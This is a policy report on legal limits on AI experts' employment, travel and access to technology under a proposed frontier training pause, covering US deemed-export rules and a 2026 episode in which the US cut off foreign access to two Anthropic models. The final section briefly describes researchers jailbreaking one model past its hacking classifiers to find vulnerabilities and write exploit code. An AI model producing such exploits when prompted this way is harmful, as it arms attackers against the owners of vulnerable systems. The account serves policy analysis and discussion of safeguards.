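# National restrictions on the movement and employment of AI experts

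## Who would be restricted, and what are the restrictions for?

States and employers have several legal means of limiting how AI experts use their expertise. A government can require a licence before a company shows certain technology to a foreign employee. An employer can use a contract to bar a departing engineer from working for competitors for some months. Some governments forbid certain former employees to work for a foreign state, and China restricts foreign travel by some of its AI specialists. These measures developed separately, in export law, labour law, secrecy law and border control.

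Restrictions on AI experts would have a new use under a proposed training pause, an agreed halt or cap on training the most capable AI models. Supporters of a pause mostly fear that such models could escape human control. No such agreement exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley who favour a halt. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in the run), tracks the specialised chips that such runs need, and restricts research into better training methods. Developers had already exceeded this cap by 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

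Engineers put out of work by a pause of this kind would still know how to train a frontier model, and a state outside the agreement could hire them to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". They roughly guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple of years. Restrictions on these engineers would serve to protect that lead, since anyone who takes working methods to a non-participating state shortens it.

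### Know-how and written secrets

Know-how here means the knowledge of how to build frontier models that people carry in their heads, much of it unwritten. One example is knowing which ideas work only at small scale. A researcher with an idea for a better training algorithm usually tries it on a small model first, because that costs little. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide (the H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia). Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and a team can find out which ones only by running larger, more expensive experiments. A company that has run many of these knows of many ideas that fail and has little reason to publish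 them. An engineer who was there for the experiments remembers enough of the failures to help a new employer avoid repeating them.

Some of that knowledge is also stored on servers as source code, experiment logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company can encrypt these files, limit who opens them and log every access. If an employee copies one anyway, investigators can try to trace the copy and a court can order its return. But customs officers cannot search a person's memory, and a former employer will struggle to prove that a good guess in a new job came from the old one. So a state that wants to control know-how must either keep people from acquiring it or restrict what they do once they have it. Only the second option is left for idled engineers, who already have the knowledge, and it limits personal liberty much more than securing a server does.

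This division may not last. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Much of the know-how would then be in model weights, which are files, and engineers' memories would matter less. That would make a pause easier in one respect, since intrusive monitoring of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person, but harder in another, since anyone who obtains the system can copy it.

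### How many people?

The number of people restricted depends on how the group is defined. In their notes on Article IX of the draft, which deals with verifying the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 470 names in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, 1,135 in Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, 559 in Meta's Llama 3 paper, and 199, 177 and 168 in the papers on three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for Anthropic and xAI, which disclose too little to count, and for other capable companies.

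The method can overcount, because a list of contributors may include people who played a small part, or undercount, because it omits colleagues who were working on something else. The companies have also grown since the draft appeared in November 2025. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), found 356 researchers across DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026, compared with 199 on the V3 paper alone. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Both companies' totals include sales, legal and support staff, and Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI companies, cautions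 that staff counts are not directly comparable between companies. Even with these caveats, the estimate of 5,000 now looks low.

A much smaller group may be critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues think it likely numbers in the hundreds, but the only evidence they give is one manager's judgement about hiring. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said in a 2025 interview that the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model was "sub-150". As a second hint, Johnston and Zegart found 31 people who are named on all seven of DeepSeek's papers. If ten leading developers each had a core of that size, the world total would be about 300, although being named on every paper does not prove that someone is indispensable.

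Estimates for the wider circles are less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees, but give no method. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, drew roughly 25,000 people in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Three meetings of that size would be enough to reach 70,000, if anyone who went to two of them were counted twice. Scher and colleagues put employment at the relevant hardware companies at around a million, based on ten firms with a total of 896,000 employees. But that total includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, and they suspect that the crucial chip researchers number only a few thousand. They suggest that from a few million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They based this range on the 8 million users of the model-sharing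 site Hugging Face in April 2025, the 4.8 million students who have taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course, and the world's estimated 47 million professional software developers.

In the later paper, Scher settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development. The policies available to a government depend on how broadly it defines the group. It could negotiate individual contracts with a few hundred people and pay them generously. Tens of thousands would require a general rule for the profession, and monitoring millions would be unrealistic.

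Most idled engineers would probably not try to continue the research. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminalizing the research would cut total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If effort were proportional to headcount, 50 to 500 of 5,000 people would remain. The critical core is about the same size, so much would depend on who those people were.

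### Where they work, and what passports they hold

Export-control law classifies people by legal status. In the United States, a "foreign person" is someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. There is no public count of frontier AI staff by legal status, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that company-level figures are not public. Researchers instead use proxies, namely where someone was born, where they earned their first degree and which visa their employer sought.

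The newest figures on where top AI researchers work come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published with the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026. According to The Information's summary, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The shares depend on which researchers are sampled. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports an older Paulson Institute count, based on NeurIPS 2022 papers, that gave American institutions 42 percent and Chinese ones 28 percent. People who publish at conferences are also an imperfect proxy for the staff of frontier companies, which leave much of their best work unpublished.

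Chinese developers rely heavily on people who have never worked or studied outside China. Of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could establish, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 80 of the full 356 researchers had ever had an American affiliation. More broadly, nearly 70 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were still there in 2025, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. An American rule about what foreigners may learn in American laboratories does not affect researchers who have stayed in China, so if a pause put them out of work, only China could restrict them.

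American companies depend much more on people from abroad. In July 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, July 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent, though no company has confirmed that figure. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it hired 11 top scientists, all of them immigrants, as the economist Britta Glennon points out.

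The foreign-born far outnumber foreign persons, because many immigrants have become citizens or permanent residents. Visa records show only some of the foreign persons. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That equals about 4 percent of its workforce in September 2026. The share of foreign persons is probably higher, since engineers also come on other visas. The company is also hiring more of them. Its certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63 (Business Today, 2026). Still, a large part of the technical staff at American laboratories must already be citizens or permanent residents, and rules about foreign persons do not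 apply to them.

Origin is also a poor guide to where people go next. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, so a low departure rate is not always reassuring.

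### Four points of control

A state that wants to keep people from spreading know-how can restrict what they learn, whom they work for, and whether they leave the country. The only other point of control is entry to another country, which that country decides.

| Point of control | Instruments | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What a person may learn | Deemed-export rules: a company may need a licence before it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Security clearances: a government decides who may see classified information, and attaches duties to the permission. | The state where the person works |
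| Whom the person may work for | Noncompete clauses: an employee promises not to join a competitor for a set time after leaving. Garden leave: the employer pays an employee through a notice period but keeps them away from work and from any other job. Bans on foreign employment: a state forbids certain people to work for foreign governments or companies. | The employer for contracts, the home state for bans |
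| Whether the person may leave | Exit approval: a person must get permission before each trip abroad. Exit bans: officials decide that a named person may not leave. | The state where the person is |
| Whether another country lets the person in | Visas and work permits | The receiving state |

Limits on learning come too late for an engineer whose work a pause has already stopped, though they could keep that engineer's colleagues from learning more. Limits on employment and departure can still affect that engineer. Participating states have little control over entry, because a non-participating state can admit the engineers it wants. For example, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants over the past two years, as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes.

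Immigration rules in a participating state could even force people to leave. Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the United States can currently stay for a 60-day grace period, which Rahman reports the Trump administration has proposed to end. If the grace period ended and a pause then closed a training team, members on work visas might have to leave almost immediately for any country that would admit them.

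American export rules on people reflect rivalry between states, and nobody designed the present controls with a pause in mind. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Just Security explains that licensing exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China. These distinctions would be wrong for a pause led by Washington and Beijing, because a Chinese engineer would face the strictest treatment even though China had joined, while an engineer from a friendly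 country that had stayed out could learn the same things freely.

Contractual controls suit a treaty poorly for a different reason. A noncompete clause protects a company's trade secrets from competitors, and the company chooses whether to enforce it. An employer with no frontier training left to do may not want to pay lawyers, or pay the salaries of people it has sent home, to serve a treaty's purposes. Security clearances protect classified information, but most of what frontier engineers know belongs to private companies and has never been classified.

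## How do deemed-export rules limit what a foreign engineer may learn?

In the United States, the deemed-export rule is the main legal limit on what a foreign engineer may learn at a private company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods and technology. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats the conversation as an export to China.

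BIS justifies the rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, by arguing that there is no more effective way to pass on sensitive know-how than to work side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. It adds that the EAR "does not regulate employment matters". A company may hire anyone immigration law allows, and the rule limits only what the company may then show that person without a licence.

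### The steps to a licence

The rule applies to "technology" and to source code. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for related work such as repairing it. The information can be in any form, including speech. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, makes nearly all non-public technology in the United States "subject to the EAR", but this only gives BIS jurisdiction. A company generally needs a licence only if the technology also appears on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of controlled items, each with its own code. Unlisted technology is labelled EAR99, and a company can share it with most people from most countries without a licence.

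A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives the technology or code orally or in writing. A laboratory tour or a whiteboard talk can therefore be a release. Knowingly giving someone a password that opens controlled files requires the same authorization as giving them the files. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, so a foreign employee may use software whose source code they may not read.

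The rule covers foreign tourists and students as well as employees. BIS assigns each person to one country, that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In BIS's example, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even when visiting the United States. If the person's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. The State Department's rules for weapons technology are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency.

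The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's assigned country and no exception applies. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The employer submits the engineer's passport, visa and work authorization, a job description, and a plan for keeping other controlled technology away from people without permission. It also submits a résumé that covers education, research and military service and explains any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions.

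The EAR give the government 90 calendar days to decide an application or refer it to the President, not counting time BIS spends waiting for missing information. That wait may be tolerable for a few specialists, but if BIS put ordinary training work on the control list, Anthropic's H-1B workers alone could require up to 219 separate applications.

A licence also requires the engineer to promise in writing not to pass on the licensed technology without whatever authorization the EAR require. Once a year, the employer must report any change in the engineer's immigration or employment status. If the engineer has left, the employer reports the departure, the reason for it and whether the new job is abroad, if it knows. BIS then ends the reporting requirement, so the government stops receiving updates just when an idled engineer would start to matter to a pause.

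Employers must address deemed-export rules when they sponsor certain work visas, including the H-1B. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes the attestation in Form I-129, the petition for a temporary foreign worker. The employer must certify whether the job will require a licence to release controlled technology to the worker. If it will, the employer must also promise to withhold the technology from the worker until it has the licence. The certification makes a company classify its technology before the worker arrives, but it places no obligation on the worker.

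### Published work and fundamental research

Much AI knowledge is outside the rule because researchers publish it, and published information is not subject to the EAR. Published information includes papers, open websites, talks at open conferences, and manuscripts that a researcher sends to a journal or conference intending them to become public. University catalogue courses are also exempt. Nobody needs a licence to teach a Chinese student in Boston any published detail of how Meta trained Llama 3.

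A second exclusion, for fundamental research, covers results that have not yet been published. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The exclusion still applies if, for example, a sponsor checks that a draft does not disclose the sponsor's confidential data, or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But once a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. Frontier laboratories that have stopped publishing their training methods have therefore made those methods subject to the EAR.

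The exclusion does not apply to technology that was already controlled. If an idled engineer takes a university post in a non-participating state, the EAR does not cover new results that the engineer intends to publish, but it still covers any controlled technology brought from the old job.

Export law lets a researcher share an open paper on better training methods with anyone in the world. Under a pause, this would leave a large gap, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods. A government that wanted to stop such papers would need a different law.

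### What the rule covers in frontier AI

BIS controls the technology behind advanced AI chips more tightly than anything else in the field, but it largely exempts foreign employees. As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, required a licence to send technology for the most powerful AI chips to any country, but exempted deemed exports. A company would need a licence to email a design for such a chip to Shanghai but not, under this control, to show it to a Chinese citizen in its California office. Other controls on the same technology could still apply.

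BIS is stricter about gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. An employer needs no licence to share this technology with a French citizen on its staff but does need one for a newly hired Chinese citizen. BIS made a general exemption for staff already employed on 6 September 2024 and covered the Chinese citizens among them with a separate general licence. It evidently saw harm in suddenly cutting off engineers who were already doing the work.

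BIS added model weights to the list in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covers the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, a hundred times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. It excludes models whose weights the developer has published, and closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Because of the second exclusion, the effective threshold rises when someone releases a stronger open model.

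BIS deliberately controlled model weights rather than know-how. It reasoned that a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while nobody can use the model without its weights or train new weights without thousands of advanced chips. If that is right, a country with few chips gains little when an engineer moves there. The argument is weaker for a state that has plenty of chips but lacks people who know how to use them, and such a state would also have the most reason to hire idled engineers.

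The control would also have exempted most people who work with model weights. It did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have handled its most advanced weights without a licence.

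The rule dealt more with staff and know-how in its security conditions for approved data centres abroad, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Operators had to treat proprietary training techniques as highly confidential and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under an American arms embargo. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The access and vetting conditions depended on employment history, so they could apply to American or British citizens as well as Chinese ones.

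None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. However, the provisions on model weights were still in the regulations on 7 August 2026, in eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

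BIS has since rewritten the chip controls, and it presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It restores earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. These provisions mainly affect who can obtain computing power, so they could hamper a foreign laboratory that had hired idled engineers but had few chips of its own.

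### Is training know-how controlled at all?

At least some unpublished knowledge of how to train a frontier model is probably "technology" in the legal sense. The definition includes spoken information, and *Above EAR99*, staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lists non-public "know-how" among the things whose transfer can be a deemed export. But the definition covers only information *necessary* for developing, producing or using an item. A working method for keeping a large training run stable may well qualify. It is less clear whether knowing which ideas failed at scale does, since a developer could build the same model without that knowledge, only more slowly and at greater cost. Knowledge of such failures accounts for much of an experienced engineer's value to a new employer.

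Teaching a foreign engineer how to train a model seems to need no licence in most cases. The 2025 entry covers the values that a model learns in training, but not the methods for producing them. Some training knowledge may come under other entries, for instance if it reveals how a controlled chip works. The rest appears to be EAR99, a classification that lets an American laboratory teach it to a Chinese employee without a licence.

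BIS could change that fairly quickly. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, it can temporarily list an emerging technology that is not yet controlled, either because the technology gives a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign-policy reasons. The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international export-control group. It can extend the listing beyond three years only if the head of BIS decides that national security or foreign policy requires it. An international pause would seem to qualify as a foreign-policy reason. The Commerce Department can also act without a published entry, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

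Whether a licence is needed can also depend on the engineer's employer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a licence. For a listed organization, the requirement can cover everything subject to the EAR, including technology that is not on the control list. BIS's FAQs apply this to an Indian engineer on sabbatical from a listed organization. The host company needs a licence even for technology it could normally share with Indian citizens without one, because sharing it with the engineer amounts to sharing it with the employer. If the engineer has permanently left the listed organization, the ordinary rules apply.

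By the same logic, an American who joined a laboratory on the Entity List and explained a former employer's secret training methods there could need a licence, even though the methods are not on any control list. BIS added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of frontier models, to the Entity List in January 2025. For a pause, listing a few laboratories in non-participating states would be far simpler than describing frontier know-how in a regulation, and the restriction would apply to citizens as well as foreigners. The listing would not stop an engineer from working at those laboratories with published methods and general skill.

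The EAR used to define a release more broadly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it also included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". On its face, that covered an engineer who moved away and used what they remembered without telling anyone. BIS (2016) rewrote this and several other definitions to make them clearer and more consistent with the rules for weapons technology, and the current version mentions only inspection and oral or written exchange. The change may have little effect on what engineers are allowed to do, since they can hardly do a new job without explaining things to colleagues. It matters more for evidence, because investigators now have to show that controlled information passed from one person to another, often in a conversation in another country.

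### Three engineers from China

In a hypothetical case, three engineers born in China do the same work at one American laboratory that trains frontier models and designs its own chips. The first is a naturalized American citizen, the second is a Chinese citizen with U.S. permanent residence (a green card), and the third is a Chinese citizen who arrived on an H-1B visa in 2025. All three later leave for a company in China.

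| | US citizen | Permanent resident | H-1B worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies gate-all-around chip technology at work | No licence | No licence | Employer needs a licence first |
| Works with the laboratory's closed model weights | No licence | No licence | No licence as a permanent regular employee, even if BIS enforced the 2025 rule |
| Learns unpublished training methods | No licence | No licence | Probably no licence under the present list |
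| Flies to China and takes the job | The deemed-export rule does not forbid it | The deemed-export rule does not forbid it | The deemed-export rule does not forbid it |
| Explains the chip technology to new colleagues | Needs authorization | Needs authorization | Needs authorization, and has promised in writing to respect the EAR |
| Explains the training methods to new colleagues | Probably free to, unless the new employer is on the Entity List | Probably free to, unless the new employer is on the Entity List | Probably free to, unless the new employer is on the Entity List |

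At work, the rule restricts only the H-1B worker, and only his access to the chip technology. The laboratory could either get a licence for him or keep him on model training and away from chip design. In the second case, he would leave the laboratory knowing less about chips than his two colleagues but as much about training.

BIS would also know the most about him. If he had a licence, it would have his résumé and his written promise, and his employer would report his departure. The deemed-export system creates no file on the citizen or the permanent resident. If the permanent resident once had a licence, BIS stopped asking about her when she got her green card. Yet the citizen may have been at the laboratory longest and know the most about its work.

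The ban on sharing controlled technology applies to all three after they have left, because a release can take place abroad and an American citizen can make one. Separate rules restrict what citizens and permanent residents may do for some foreign employers, including certain chip plants. But the deemed-export rule does not let officials stop any of the three at the airport or cancel an employment contract, and American investigators may never learn of a violation in a Beijing office.

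### The dispute over nationality

Officials have argued for two decades over whether a person's most recent citizenship is the right test. In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, criticized BIS for ignoring country of birth and recommended that BIS consider it as well. Under BIS's policy, an Iranian-born Canadian citizen counted as Canadian and could learn things in an American laboratory that BIS would not have let an Iranian citizen learn. In November 2004, BIS told exporters in its *"Deemed Export" Questions and Answers* that the policy had not changed.

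BIS asked for comments on the proposal in 2005. Universities and companies objected that a birthplace test would treat long-settled citizens of allied countries as suspects and greatly increase the number of licences. BIS dropped the idea in 2006 and appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee of outside experts. In December 2007 the committee reported that the whole system no longer suited a world in which much advanced research took place outside the United States. It recommended that BIS control fewer technologies and look more closely at the people who received them, considering birthplace, earlier countries of residence and past activities as well as citizenship. BIS kept its test, and the EAR still use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

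The Inspector General's concern is fairly serious for a training pause. If BIS treated nationals of non-participating states more strictly, a person could change category by becoming a permanent resident elsewhere. BIS already treats a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Singapore last year as Singaporean. A rule based on birthplace would be hard to evade, but Sheehan and Zhuang's findings suggest that it would flag many people who never leave.

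The EAR already use a different test for some companies abroad. A foreign company that lawfully holds controlled American technology can qualify to share it with employees from third countries by, for example, screening them for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries. Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but BIS presumes a risk of diversion if the employee has such contacts.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence before someone in Japan gives controlled technology to a non-resident. A foreigner becomes a resident after six months in the country or on starting work at an office there, so until May 2022 the rule usually did not cover a foreign engineer with a job in Tokyo, even on the first day. Since then, the Japanese government has also required a licence for sharing controlled technology with residents under strong foreign influence, who can include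 Japanese citizens. This group covers people who work under contract for a foreign government or company, get a quarter or more of their income from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's instructions. The American deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens, even if they are on a foreign government's payroll.

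## What happened when the United States barred foreign staff from Anthropic's models?

Until June 2026, American export law did little to limit what foreign employees could learn at a frontier AI company. That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models. The department dropped the last of these restrictions 18 days later. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

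### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Dawn quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

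Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how BIS has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers. This far broader letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination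 in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

Anthropic and many journalists described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals", but the legal category of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents. The looser wording helped start a rumour that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, could not use his employer's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful AI* points out that he has a green card, so the order did not apply to him.

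Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the ban did not cover. It left its older models running. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

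After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version made for the public.

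The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

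Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Sacks said the jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses a third explanation, from a press report with a single source. According to that report, officials believed that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

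The third explanation would fit the order best, because a rule against foreign users at least addresses the danger of a foreign laboratory copying the model. Such a rule does not stop American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works just as well.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later ran its own comparison, in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit code. If these results are right, the technique would have given Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model.

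That does not show that Fable 5 was safe from a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Hoefer makes the best case for acting early, arguing that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Commerce Department had acted on its evaluation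 of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessments. Anthropic says researchers at the centre have tested its old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong, which makes the sudden shutdown harder to explain.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

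Both grounds assume that something is being exported. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent to the customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to support the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote, and Congress would have little need for it if BIS already had that power.

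Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds another difficulty in BIS's own rules. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also lets foreign employees have object code, even though engineers can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from it to source code. This would weaken any reply from the department that a foreign laboratory could extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions.

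Rozenshtein considers the order more defensible if the exported item is the model's answer. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, for example, might count as technology under the EAR. That theory would justify a ban on dangerous answers, but to ban all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disputed whether the filters could do this.

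The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and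 Energy departments. That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not explain how the department could also rely on section 4817 without following that section's own process.

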